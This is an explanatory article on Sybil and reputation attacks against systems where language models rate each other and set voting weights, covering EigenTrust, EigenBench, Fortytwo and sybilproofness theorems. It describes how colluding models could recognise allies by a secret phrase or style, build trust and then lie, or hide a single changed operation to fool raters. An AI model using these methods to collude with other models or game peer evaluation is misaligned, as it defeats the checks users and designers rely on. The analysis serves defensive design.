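# Sybil and reputation attacks on language models that set each other's voting weights

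## How models that rate each other come to hold unequal votes

Different language models make different mistakes, so some systems put one question to several models and combine the answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. Another is to have the models score each other's answers and give more weight to the votes of models that receive high scores. Such a system is open to two kinds of attack. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many names and collects a vote for each. In a reputation attack, a participant raises its own standing, or lowers a rival's, without answering any better. Computer scientists studied both attacks in the file-sharing networks of the early 2000s, and designers of model groups now borrow the defences they built.

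### One round of rating

For example, five models might each answer a question about a tenancy dispute, then read the other four answers and score each one from 1 to 5. Such a score, or a ranking in systems that use rankings, is a *peer rating*. Each model is a *rater* when it scores the other answers and a *candidate* when the other models score its own.

The ratings decide which answer goes to the user and change each model's *voting weight*, which is how much its vote or rating counts in the group's decision. If the five models start with equal weights, each holds a fifth of the total. After the round, a model whose answer scored well holds more than a fifth, and one whose answer scored badly holds less. Between questions, the system keeps a *reputation* for each model, a record of past performance or past ratings from which it computes the next weight. On the next question, it multiplies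 each rater's scores by that rater's weight, adds up the results for each answer and sends the user the answer with the highest total. If answers are short enough that models can give the same one, such as a number or a letter, the system can instead add up the weights of the models that gave each answer.

*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) has every model rank all the answers, including its own, with the names removed and the order shuffled. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) has models compare answers in pairs and bars them from judging their own. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) can either take a plain average of the scores or first estimate each rater's habits from the scores alone and then give erratic raters less weight.

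Unequal weights can overturn a clear majority. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten models that must find the centre of a circle. Seven correctly answer (3, −1), and three answer (3, 1). If each of the seven has weight 1, the wrong answer wins if each of the three has a weight above 7/3, or about 2.3. A capable model could reach that weight by answering honestly for long enough, and then lie. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that changing the weights can change which of the given answers wins but cannot add an answer that no model gave. An attacker who wants a particular falsehood to win must therefore get some model to submit it.

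### Why the weights are circular

A designer who had *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer or quality measure known independently of the raters, could set each model's voting weight by testing it. Often there is no ground truth, as with tenancy advice or the kindness of a reply, which *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) measures by having models judge each other. Majority voting does not help with long answers either, because, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) points out, it suits only tasks with a small set of possible answers, like multiple-choice questions. Designers can use peer ratings instead, and weight them in the hope that models that answer well also judge well.

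How much a rating counts depends on the rater's weight, which in turn depends on other models' ratings and those models' weights. This process can set weights without checking whether any answer is correct. A *trust matrix* shows these dependencies in a table, where row *i* gives how rater *i* divides one unit of trust among the candidates. Here is an invented example for four models.

| Rater | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C | Trust in D |
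|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Each model starts with a weight of 0.25. A model's new weight is the sum of the trust it receives, with each rater's share multiplied by that rater's weight. Model A receives 0.25 × 0.8 from B and 0.25 × 0.1 from each of C and D, which adds up to 0.25. The other models also stay at 0.25, so each pair keeps half the vote however often the calculation runs. Either pair could be right, and the other could be copies of one careless model, but swapping the two pairs' names leaves the table unchanged. A *symmetric rule*, one that depends only on the pattern of ratings and treats no participant as special in advance, therefore has to give both pairs equal weight.

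Something from outside must break the tie, such as a batch of questions with known answers or *trusted raters*, models or people whose honesty the designer assumes from the start. Without either, the designer needs an assumption about the raters as a whole. *The Metanym Game* (2026), a benchmark in which models grade each other with no answer key, assumes that the graders have only the truth in common. A bloc of models from one vendor with a common bias would violate that assumption, so the benchmark uses a panel from several vendors and checks for shared bias.

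### Closed panels and open networks

How much damage the loop can do depends on who can enter it. In a closed panel, the operator picks the models, so no outsider can add a rater. Most research systems, including *EigenBench*, are closed. An open network accepts models from anyone.

*LLM-Net* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes an open network on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep jointly and no single one can rewrite. When a user sends in a question, a coordinator, itself a language model, picks several respondents to propose and debate answers, while validators check and record the exchange. An automatic contract pays everyone who took part. Before the round closes, each respondent writes feedback on the others. The network keeps this feedback as text and has no numerical reputation score. Coordinators read the old comments when they choose respondents for later questions,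 so a model's influence depends on whether a coordinator invites it.

In a very small trial, Chong and colleagues asked for the smallest prime number after 60 and had one model play three respondents, instructed to act at low, medium and high intelligence. They repeated this with four different models. They report that the coordinator dropped the weakest respondent after it promoted itself and unfairly criticised the strongest. The printed comments do not support the claim of self-promotion. In its comments on itself, the weakest respondent listed "basic but correct points" in the Llama 3.1 run and wrote that its contributions "lacked depth" in the GPT-4o run. Chong and colleagues did not instruct any respondent to cheat, so the trial gives no evidence on whether written feedback would work against a respondent that cheats.

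### Who would attack, and what is only bias

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, classifies attackers by motive as selfish or malicious. Selfish attackers manipulate reputations for their own benefit, while malicious attackers try to degrade other participants' reputations or stop the system from working. The survey treats every attacker as an insider with legitimate access and focuses mainly on coalitions.

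Among language models, the operator of many nodes has the plainest motive to attack. An open network pays for work, so twenty accounts that vote for each other may earn more than one account would. A developer has a different motive, because a high rank helps sell its model. A rater paid for its scores can save effort by guessing what the majority will say, or it can sell good scores. Other attackers may only want a false answer to reach the user. Zhang and colleagues assume this kind of adversary, who controls a fixed number of models and may have them behave honestly until the attack.

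A *colluding group* consists of participants, under one owner or several, that rate each other favourably by agreement or by a shared signal. Models can produce the same pattern without any agreement through *self-preference*, a tendency to score their own answers, or those of related models, higher than their quality warrants. A model's ratings may also shift with what it has just read. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) estimates how far each judge's scores move after it sees other models' answers, and cautions that a statistical model can give stable estimates even when the ratings do not reflect quality. In the table above, C and D could be colluding, or they could be related models with the same preferences. The distinction matters for defence because a fine may deter someone who has money at stake but does not change a preference that a model acquired in training.

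### The same problem in file sharing

In peer-to-peer file sharing, users copied music directly from each other's computers, with no central shop to vouch for the files. The record industry hired firms to flood the networks with damaged copies. In 2004 Liang, Kumar and colleagues surveyed KaZaA, the most popular such network, for *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems*. They found that more than half the copies of many recent hits were damaged. KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2 per cent of the copies in the survey carried a rating, and for the song "My Band" about half of the well-rated copies were bad. False ratings were most common among the songs with the most damaged copies, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the polluters rated their own files. The match is loose, since over half the copies of "Toxic" were damaged but only 2 per cent of its well-rated copies were. Some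 damage came from users who botched a recording, which is the file-sharing counterpart of unintended bias.

Maze, a file-sharing network run by a team at Peking University, scored users with points instead of opinions. Users earned 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded and paid at most 1 point for each megabyte they downloaded, so two users who sent each other ten gigabytes both gained at least 5,000 points. *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2007) examined one month of logs and found 73 pairs who uploaded more to each other than to everyone else. It also found what looked like throwaway accounts, which spent their free starting points on downloads from one main account and then disappeared. The logs could not prove intent, though one user uploaded the same 3-gigabyte disc image 29 times.

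*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed an influential method that weights each user's ratings by that user's own standing, on the argument that people who share honest files are also likely to rate honestly. The method adds trusted raters, called pre-trusted peers, to break up groups that praise only each other. Much of this reasoning has been applied to language models, but what they rate can be harder to check. Someone who downloads a damaged song can hear the damage, whereas a model that rates legal advice has only its own judgement, which comes from the same training as its own answers.

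### Four points of attack

Hoffman and colleagues sort attacks on reputation systems into five classes:

- Self-promotion: attackers falsely raise their own reputation.
- Whitewashing: attackers escape a bad record, typically by coming back under a new name.
- Slander: attackers file false reports to lower someone else's reputation.
- Orchestrated attacks: a group mixes these methods and divides up the roles. One team may behave well and lend its standing to another that cheats, until the two swap places.
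- Denial of service: attackers keep the system from computing reputations or passing them on.

Newer lists of attacks are similar. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) names Sybil attacks, whitewashing, collusion, bad-mouthing and oscillation, in which a participant builds up a reputation to exploit it. Self-promotion and slander partly overlap in a trust matrix because each row adds up to one, so a rater that gives an ally more trust must give the others less in total.

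For language models it helps to ask which part of the rating round the attacker gets hold of.

*Sybil identities* are participants that look separate but belong to one party. Where an identity is only a cryptographic key, a new one costs almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a public blockchain registry of AI agents and reviews of them. Using records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, it flagged 73.5, 59.2 and 90.6 per cent of the reviewers as coordinated Sybils. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but they can do so from a second account, and the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 US cents on the most expensive of the three chains. Each reviewer is an account address that a person, a script or a model may control, so these figures are evidence about cheap identities, not about how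 models judge. A rule is *sybilproof* if no participant can gain by adding identities. Even a perfect check on ownership would leave a problem that file sharing did not have, because ten honest owners may all run the same model and its errors would then be counted ten times. Zhang and colleagues cap the influence of such clones, but they assume that the system knows which model each participant runs.

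A rater can give false scores under its own name. The usual remedy is *robust aggregation*, which combines scores by a rule, such as the median, that limits the effect of extreme values. If four raters give an answer 4, 4, 4 and 5 and a fifth gives it 1, the mean drops to 3.6 while the median stays at 4. If three of the five gave it 1, the median would drop to 1.

Colluding models must know which answers came from their allies, so many designs hide the names. A model's style may still identify it. In *Forty Questions* (2026), a scoring program identified the exact model about 92 per cent of the time from one-word answers to forty questions, and half the time from ten. A rater in a voting round has a harder task, because it may see only one answer to a question it did not choose. But that answer can be several paragraphs long, and colluders can agree beforehand on a phrase that identifies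 them.

A candidate can attack through its answer, either by writing to please the raters or by hiding an error where they are unlikely to look. Hoffman and colleagues have no class for such attacks, and Zhang and colleagues took one from software testing. In two of their attacks, a malicious model takes an honest solution and changes a single arithmetic operation or boundary value. This requires no extra accounts, false scores or allies, so a developer with only one model on a closed panel could do it.

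## From ratings to weights: the two main calculations

Groups of language models often use one of two calculations to turn peer ratings into voting weights. The eigenvector method, which comes from EigenTrust, computes every model's weight at once from the whole trust matrix. The Bradley–Terry method estimates each answer's quality from pairwise comparisons, and the system then adjusts each rater's reputation after every round. Under the eigenvector method, an attacker needs high ratings from models that already hold weight. In Fortytwo, which uses the Bradley–Terry method, an attacker can also gain weight by predicting which answers the others will prefer.

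### The eigenvector method

Kamvar and colleagues start from each user's own experience. In EigenTrust, user *i* counts the satisfactory downloads from user *j* and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, which gives a total sᵢⱼ. The algorithm replaces negative totals with zero and divides each total by the sum of all that user's totals:

cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0)

If a user's totals for three peers are 8, 2 and −5, the negative total is set to 0 and the others are divided by their sum, 10, which gives trust of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. These shares make up one row of the trust matrix. Without the division, a dishonest user could inflate its friends' trust by awarding them a million points each.

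The division also loses information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. The peer with a total of −5 gets the same zero as a stranger. A user who rates two peers equally gives them the same shares whether the user finds both excellent or both mediocre.

To get from one user's opinions to a weight for everybody, user *i* could ask its acquaintances about other peers and weight each opinion by its trust in the acquaintance. It could then ask the acquaintances' acquaintances, and so on. If enough chains of trust connect the users, everyone who carries on like this arrives at the same list of weights, whoever they asked first. In that list, the weight tⱼ of participant *j* satisfies

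tⱼ = t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ

This equation expresses the calculation from the earlier four-model example. The weights that satisfy it form a left eigenvector of the matrix. A computer can find them by starting with equal weights and applying the equation repeatedly until the weights stop changing. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 users, this took fewer than ten passes. To make sure the weights do stop changing, they have every user place some trust in a few trusted raters.

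Here is an invented example with three models that may not rate themselves.

| Rater | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With equal starting weights of a third, the first pass simply averages each column, giving A 0.47, B 0.37 and C 0.17. In the second pass A's ratings count for more than C's, and the weights become 0.39, 0.39 and 0.21. In later passes the weights move up and down by smaller and smaller amounts and settle at about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20.

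Model A still leads, but by less than under plain averaging. Its ratings now carry the most weight, and because it cannot rate itself, all of that weight goes to B and C. Model C gains most from the change because A rates it higher than B does. Barring self-ratings also limits each model to half of the total weight, because a model can receive at most all the weight that the others hold.

In *PRD*, Li, Patel and Du (2023) used an early version of this loop for language models. Their models compare pairs of answers, and each model's weight as a reviewer comes from its own win rate as a contestant, recalculated until the weights stop changing. At every pass they rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes zero, which gives the weakest model's reviews no weight. They also let models judge their own answers, because the results got worse when they set the weight of self-reviews to zero.

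### How EigenBench fills in the trust matrix

When a model reads two essays on friendship, there are no downloads to count, so a system needs another way to produce the rows of trust. Chang and colleagues presented one, EigenBench, at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. This benchmark ranks models by how well their behaviour fits a written list of criteria, for instance on kindness or conservatism.

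For each comparison, a program picks a scenario, such as a question from the forum r/AskReddit, and has two models respond to it. These models do not know the criteria or that they will be judged. The program then draws a judge at random from the whole group, so a model sometimes judges its own response. The judge writes a short reflection on each response and then picks the better one or declares a tie. It does not know which models it is comparing. Chang and colleagues tested separately whether allied models can use a secret word to identify themselves to each other.

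Many judges favour the response they read first or the one they read last. EigenBench therefore runs every comparison in both orders and records a tie if the judge's preference flips. In a test of five small models, GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever response came first in both orders in 42 per cent of pairs when it gave its verdict in a single step. That fell to 24 per cent when it wrote separate reflections beforehand.

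EigenBench then fits a statistical model to the verdicts, which gives each candidate *j* a strength sᵢⱼ according to judge *i*. If we ignore ties, the chance that the judge prefers *j* to *k* is sᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ). Each judge has its own set of strengths because judges may read the criteria differently. When Chang and colleagues had one model play 20 historical figures, the religious and the secular figures applied the same kindness criteria in different ways. EigenBench divides each strength by the judge's total to get a row of trust, so strengths of 6, 3 and 1 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each share estimates how often the judge would pick that candidate's response as the best of all, though ties pull the shares closer together.

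The last step is the eigenvector equation. Chang and colleagues prefer it to a plain average because they assume that a model whose own behaviour fits the criteria better is also better at judging other models against them. They expect this to hold for kindness but have doubts about plain speaking, since a plainspoken model may be no better at recognising plain speech. Li and colleagues likewise assume that better contestants make better reviewers, and EigenTrust relies on the same idea. If the assumption is false for some task, the equation gives models extra voting weight for a skill unrelated to judging.

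### How well EigenBench ranks honest models

Chang and colleagues tested the method against known answers using GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered 448 questions. Judges then saw the letters two models had chosen and said which they thought was right, without seeing the answer key. If both models had chosen the same letter, the program recorded a tie.

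The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of about 0.77 with the ranking by true accuracy. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. EigenBench put 93 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models in the right order, and it placed the four weakest models exactly. Five of the twelve wrong pairs involved Kimi K2, which was third by accuracy but eighth in EigenBench's ranking.

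Chang and colleagues calculate that a random ranking would do this well about once in two hundred thousand tries. But a random ranking is a weak comparison, and they do not report how a plain average of the same judgments would have done. A plain average would probably have done about as well, because the weights were nearly equal, ranging from 0.048 to 0.076 when an equal share would be 0.067. The test is good evidence that models can rank each other without an answer key, but almost no evidence that the eigenvector weights help them do it.

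Weights differ more between models when the judges assess behaviour. For kindness in a group of eight models, the scores that Chang and colleagues report work out to about 17 per cent of the total weight for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

Kindness has no answer key, so the study had seven people, including some of its authors, make the same comparisons. The distance between two judges was the sum of the differences between their trust in each model. On average, two people were 0.3133 apart, and a person and a model were 0.3130 apart. The human figure is probably too low, because the printed formula also averages in each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Leaving out those zeros raises it to about 0.37. A typical model would then agree with a typical person more closely than another person did, which strengthens the result. However, the check tests individual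 judges rather than the weighted result, and seven people is a small sample.

Adding honest models to the group changed the existing scores only slightly. Chang and colleagues began with four models and added two from Anthropic. Grok 4 lost 23 points on a scale where 1500 is an equal share, so its weight relative to the other three fell by roughly an eighth. The scores of those three changed by no more than 11 points each.

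### Fortytwo's comparisons and reputations

In Fortytwo, Larin and colleagues use peer ratings to choose an answer for the user, so the weights must be ready before each question arrives. Every node, a computer running one of the models, first writes an answer, then compares randomly chosen pairs of the other nodes' answers and briefly explains each verdict. Each node makes up to three times as many comparisons as there are answers. The random choice depends on the latest state of the blockchain, so nodes cannot know their pairs in advance.

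The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons, turns these verdicts into a ranking. It gives each answer a quality score π and assumes that raters prefer answer *i* to answer *j* with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

An answer with a score of 3 should thus beat an answer with a score of 1 three times out of four. The system searches for the scores that make the verdicts it received most probable, and the answer with the highest score wins. It still finds the best-fitting scores when the verdicts are inconsistent, for example when raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

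Reputation enters as a multiplier on each comparison. A verdict from a node with a reputation of 0.8 counts as much as two identical verdicts from nodes with reputations of 0.4. The reputation itself mixes two records:

R = α × (ranking accuracy) + (1 − α) × (answers won)

Both records are running averages that count recent rounds more than old ones. Larin and colleagues define the first, "accuracy", as the share of the node's comparisons that match the final ranking, so it measures agreement with the group's own result, not whether the node judges correctly. The second is the share of rounds that the node's own answer won. They also mention comparing nodes' rankings with known answers as a separate safeguard, and new nodes must pass tests, but neither check appears in this formula.

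Suppose that four raters wrongly prefer answer X and a fifth correctly prefers Y. All five start with a ranking accuracy of 0.8. This is a running average, and each round moves it a tenth of the way toward 1 if the rater preferred the winning answer, or toward 0 if not. Answer X wins, so the four who were wrong rise to 0.82 and the one who was right falls to 0.72. After ten such rounds, their ranking accuracies are 0.93 and 0.28.

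Unless α is very small, most of a typical node's reputation is also likely to come from siding with the majority rather than from writing winning answers. Only one answer wins each round, so in a group of 35 nodes the average share of rounds won is about 0.03. A node that compares answers by tossing a coin still agrees with the final ranking about half the time.

### Weights from duels, and weights from the data

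In other systems, a model's reputation does not depend on how it judges. In *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), two models at a time respond to the same instruction, and the rest of the group scores both responses out of ten. The system averages those scores, weighting each by the judge's reputation. The winner's reputation then rises and the loser's falls, so a model gains weight as a judge only by winning as a candidate. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) uses much the same formula, but changes a model's reputation by less as it takes part in more contests.

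The formula that Jiang and colleagues print does not reward beating a stronger opponent more than beating a weaker one, although they say it does, as in chess ratings. The term that compares the two models' reputations uses only the size of the difference, so it is the same whichever model wins. For a given margin of victory, a favourite that beats a much weaker model can gain as much as an outsider that beats the favourite. A model with a high reputation could then raise it further by beating weak opponents, and the system picks most opponents with little regard to strength.

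Votes also have a more lasting effect here than in Fortytwo, because after each batch of duels all the models train on the results to prefer winning responses to losing ones. The main experiment used ten versions of one Qwen model and compared the procedure with four methods in which a model trains on its own output. The procedure came first or joint first on ten of twelve tests. Those scores reflect the combined effect of the training, the duels and the weights.

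A third option is to estimate each judge's reliability from the comparisons themselves. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) extends the Bradley–Terry model with one number per judge for how sharply that judge separates better answers from worse ones. Judges with low numbers count for less, however good or bad their own answers are. The framework ranked models better than unweighted versions did, but it assumes that judges make mistakes independently, which copies of one model are unlikely to do.

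### Giving every rater an equal vote

A system can also skip the weights. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, six GPT-4o and Claude models rank all six answers to each question, and every ranking counts equally. The study's preferred method for combining the rankings is the Kemeny–Young rule. Six answers can be ordered in 720 ways, and the rule picks the order that disagrees with the models' rankings on the fewest pairs in total.

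The study compares the results with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of model responses. On GPQA, the peer ranking of the six models had a Kendall's tau of 0.733 with the public ranking, so 13 of 15 pairs were in the same order. On creative writing it was 0.867, or 14 of 15. These figures come from fewer models than EigenBench's similar 0.77 and are based on public votes, while EigenBench's test measured correct answers.

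In the study's own table, ranking models by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tracked human preferences more closely than peer ranking did, with a tau of 0.894 against 0.733. This contradicts the study's claim that peer ranking does better than test accuracy on every benchmark.

Equal votes dilute a model's bias towards itself but don't remove it. On a general set of questions, the newest GPT-4o model had an average rank of 2.40 when the rule included each model's ranking of its own answer, and 2.71 when it did not. No other model's average rank changed by more than 0.13.

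### What the weights add in Fortytwo

Fortytwo's main result is on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. Larin and colleagues, who all work for the company behind the network, report that the network answered 85.90 per cent correctly, against 68.69 per cent for a majority vote among the same models. It also scored 84.4 per cent on a set of programming problems and 96.66 per cent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They estimate that it uses about 40 times as much computation as asking one model once.

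The score for the majority vote looks too low. The group consisted of 12 copies of GLM-4.5, 17 of gpt-oss-120b and 7 of Qwen3 235B, a total of 36, although Larin and colleagues give its size as 35. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports GPQA scores of 79.1 per cent for GLM-4.5 and 81.1 per cent for Qwen3 235B. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 67.1, 73.1 or 80.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, depending on the reasoning effort the user sets. Larin and colleagues do not state which setting they used. Even at the lowest setting, the group's members would average about 74 per cent, five points above their majority vote. Test conditions differ between papers, and a group whose members share mistakes can do worse than its average member. Still, a well-run majority vote would probably have trailed Fortytwo by less than 17 points.

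Larin and colleagues ran a second experiment that better shows how much the weights help, in which they removed one part of the system at a time. The full system scored 84.9 per cent in this experiment, one percentage point below the headline figure.

| Version of Fortytwo | Correct on GPQA Diamond | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 84.9% | – |
| All raters count equally | 83.2% | 1.7 |
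| One model does all the ranking | 82.4% | 2.5 |
| Raters give no written reasons | 79.6% | 5.3 |
| All answers use one randomness setting | 75.8% | 9.1 |

The paper prints the last loss as 10.1 points, which does not match its own scores.

Removing the weights lowered the score by 1.7 points, or between three and four questions out of 198. The table gives no margin of error, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. Making raters explain their verdicts made three times as much difference, and varying the randomness of the answers made more than five times as much. Even if we accept the low score for the majority vote, pairwise comparison with equal weights accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement over majority voting.

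Larin and colleagues also added an irrelevant remark about a cat on a roof to each question and relabelled the answer options. Fortytwo lost 0.12 points, while five leading models working alone lost between 1.2 and 10.8. This test measures resistance to distraction. Larin and colleagues present it as resistance to prompt injection, but in that attack someone hides instructions in the text that a model reads, and the remark about the cat contains no instructions.

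Weighting may have gained little here because all three models are strong and differ little in quality. It might help more in an open network, which would also attract weak and careless nodes. But in a closed panel of good models, a designer could give every rater an equal vote, losing a point or two of accuracy and leaving attackers no reputation to build up.

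## How extra identities gain weight

When all votes count equally, an attacker with four accounts outvotes three honest raters. Two results from the 2000s limit how much it helps to start new accounts with little weight and make them earn more. In an open network, there is no way to tell how many parties own the accounts, and no symmetric rule for ranking participants can make extra accounts useless in every case. How much the attacker gains depends on how much trust passes between the attacker's accounts and the honest ones.

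### Why an open network cannot count owners

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines how a computer can tell whether two accounts on a network belong to different parties. If a trusted agency certifies the owners, the computer can rely on the agency. Otherwise it must test the accounts itself or rely on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur proves that either method lets one party pose as several unless the network meets very demanding conditions.

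Two accounts can prove that they have separate owners only by doing something that one owner could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same minute. But if the test is easy enough for an honest participant with one graphics card, an attacker with 64 such cards can pass as 64 participants. The network must also test every account at the same moment. If it tests newcomers as they arrive, one machine can solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another. A network could avoid this timing problem by making each account store a large block of random data and repeatedly checking that the data is still there. Honest participants would then have to give up most of their storage to the test.

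Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a newcomer needs ten existing accounts to vouch for it. An attacker who already has ten accounts can vouch for as many new ones as it likes. An attacker with a single machine can also create extra identities if 100 honest participants test newcomers at different times. The attacker shows one name to the first ten participants, another to the next ten, and so on, and ends up with ten names, each with ten participants vouching for it.

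A network without an authority can keep Sybils out only if all participants have nearly identical resources and all test every account at the same moment. If they accept accounts that others vouch for, they must also require more participants to vouch for each one than there are dishonest participants. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions. His four proofs are short and hard to dispute. The claim about large networks is a judgement, but it has held up well. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still traces the weakness of peer-to-peer networks to the lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

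Limiting Sybil accounts without eliminating them may not be enough. Suppose a voting system gives correct results as long as fewer than a third of its accounts are dishonest. If tests limit each attacker to ten accounts and each honest party has one, the system is safe only while fewer than one party in 21 is dishonest, because one attacker among 20 honest parties holds ten of the 30 accounts.

### Why no symmetric rule is sybilproof

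A network that cannot count owners cannot rely on a symmetric weighting rule to make extra accounts useless, unless the rule is a trivial one that ranks everyone equally. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved this in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. In their analysis, extra accounts help an attacker if one of its accounts can draw level with or overtake a participant who ranked above it. The attacker may choose any ratings for its own accounts and may move the trust it already receives between them, but it cannot change how honest participants rate each other. A rule that no attacker can exploit in this way is "rank-sybilproof", a term Loiseau (2016) uses in *Network Economics*.

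In the proof, the attacker copies the whole pattern of ratings. In the earlier example of three models, the eigenvector method gave A a weight of 0.42, B 0.38 and C 0.20. Suppose the owner of C opens three new accounts, A′, B′ and C′, and has them rate each other exactly as A, B and C do. The trust matrix now contains the same pattern twice. A symmetric rule does not depend on names, so it must give A′ the same weight as A, which means the owner of the lowest-ranked model now has an account tied for first place.

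This argument applies to every symmetric rule that ever ranks one participant above another, however the rule calculates weights. Equal voting passes the test only because it ranks all accounts equally, but the owner of four accounts still casts four votes.

Under the eigenvector method, no trust passes between the two copies, so if all six accounts start with equal weights, each copy keeps half the total. Accounts A and A′ end with 0.21 each. The attacker holds 0.10 through C and 0.50 through the new accounts, so its share rises from 0.20 to 0.60 without the attacker improving an answer or persuading an honest model to rate it higher.

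To make a full copy, an attacker must create as many new accounts as the network has participants and copy every rating. For a group like Fortytwo's, with 36 nodes, that means 36 new accounts and up to 1,260 ratings. The attacker must also see how everyone rates everyone else, which is easy if the system publishes its ratings but hard if it keeps them on a private server.

According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one account. Every symmetric rule therefore fails in some network, but one extra account doesn't necessarily help the attacker in every network.

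In PageRank, the method Google introduced for ranking web pages, an owner can multiply a page's score several times over by adding a second page, the equivalent of an extra account. PageRank is an eigenvector calculation with an added random jump. A page's score is the share of time spent there by a reader who follows links at random but at each step has a 15 per cent chance of jumping to a page picked at random from the whole web. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, describe an owner whose page links only to a second page, which links only back. A reader who arrives at the first page returns two steps later unless a jump intervenes, so the chance of returning this way is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. Each arrival then produces 1 / (1 − 0.72) visits on average, or about 3.6. Hopcroft and Sheldon put the usual gain at a factor of three to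 four.

They also object that Cheng and Friedman's standard is very strong, since it requires that no participant can ever improve its rank with Sybils. A rule fails this standard whether it lets an attacker pass one close rival or control the whole vote. The theorem is therefore no reason to abandon symmetric rules if the possible gain is small. Asymmetric rules, which measure trust outward from a chosen starting point, can avoid the theorem's result.

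### Networks that keep accounts of work

Cheng and Friedman look at the attacker's best single account. In a vote, all of the attacker's accounts count, so their total weight matters more. Research on networks that record work is closer to this case because an attacker there can also profit from each Sybil separately.

Some networks give participants who do work for others priority when they want work done themselves. An open network of language models could do the same, giving priority to the questions of nodes that answer other nodes' questions. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, study rules that score each participant by the work it has done minus the work it has received. They set out to prove that, under reasonable assumptions, an attacker can always use Sybils to get work done without doing any in return.

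Suppose Ana's node has received work from Ben's, so it gives some weight to Ben's reports. If a stranger does a job for Ben and Ben reports it, Ana's node raises the stranger's score enough to do some work for the stranger in return. If Ben invents the stranger, Ana's node receives the same report about an account it has never dealt with, so a symmetric rule must assign the same score. The invented account then receives work from Ana's node, although nobody did the job Ben reported. When that account's score runs out, Ben can repeat the process with a new one.

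The theorem assumes that the rule is symmetric, that it ignores accounts with no recorded work, that a single report can raise a stranger's score and that nobody gains by misreporting their own work. A designer would want most of these properties. For example, newcomers would find it hard to join a network in which no recommendation ever helps a stranger.

In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Ana's node accepted Ben's report only because Ben had earlier done real work for it, and Seuken and Parkes did not count that work as part of what the attack requires. If we count it, the argument shows only that Ben gets a return on honest work, not that the return is unlimited. According to Stannat and colleagues, Seuken and Parkes agreed.

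Stannat and colleagues then restore the result by adding the condition that when Ben recommends a second account, the first account's score does not fall. Under that condition, Ben can earn Ana's trust once and use it through any number of invented accounts, so there is no limit to what he can gain from the original work. They found this property in several existing systems.

Seuken and Parkes (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. If trusting Ben means serving every newcomer he recommends, however many there are, no rule can prevent unlimited gains. With a weaker form of trust, they found a rule that limits the gains but does not eliminate them.

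A designer can cap the gain by giving all the accounts that Ben recommends no more total weight than one of them would receive alone. This also hurts honest newcomers, who get less if Ben has recommended many others. The trust matrix already has such a limit, because each rater divides one unit of trust, however many allies it has.

That limit applies only to trust that attackers give each other. In the example, Ana's node gives a new account nothing until somebody reports work, but a peer-rating system sends each new account's answers to the honest raters, so every Sybil can collect trust from them directly. A voting weight also lasts longer than a score for work, because voting does not use it up.

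### The attackers' share of the weight

Let *p* be the share of their trust that honest raters give to attackers, and *q* the share that attackers give to honest models. Let *S* be the attackers' combined weight, so that the honest models hold 1 − *S*. In each pass of the eigenvector calculation, the attackers receive *p* of the honest models' weight and keep 1 − *q* of their own:

new *S* = (1 − *S*)*p* + *S*(1 − *q*)

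The weights stop changing when the attackers gain as much from the honest models as they give back, which happens when (1 − *S*)*p* = *Sq*. Solving for *S* gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

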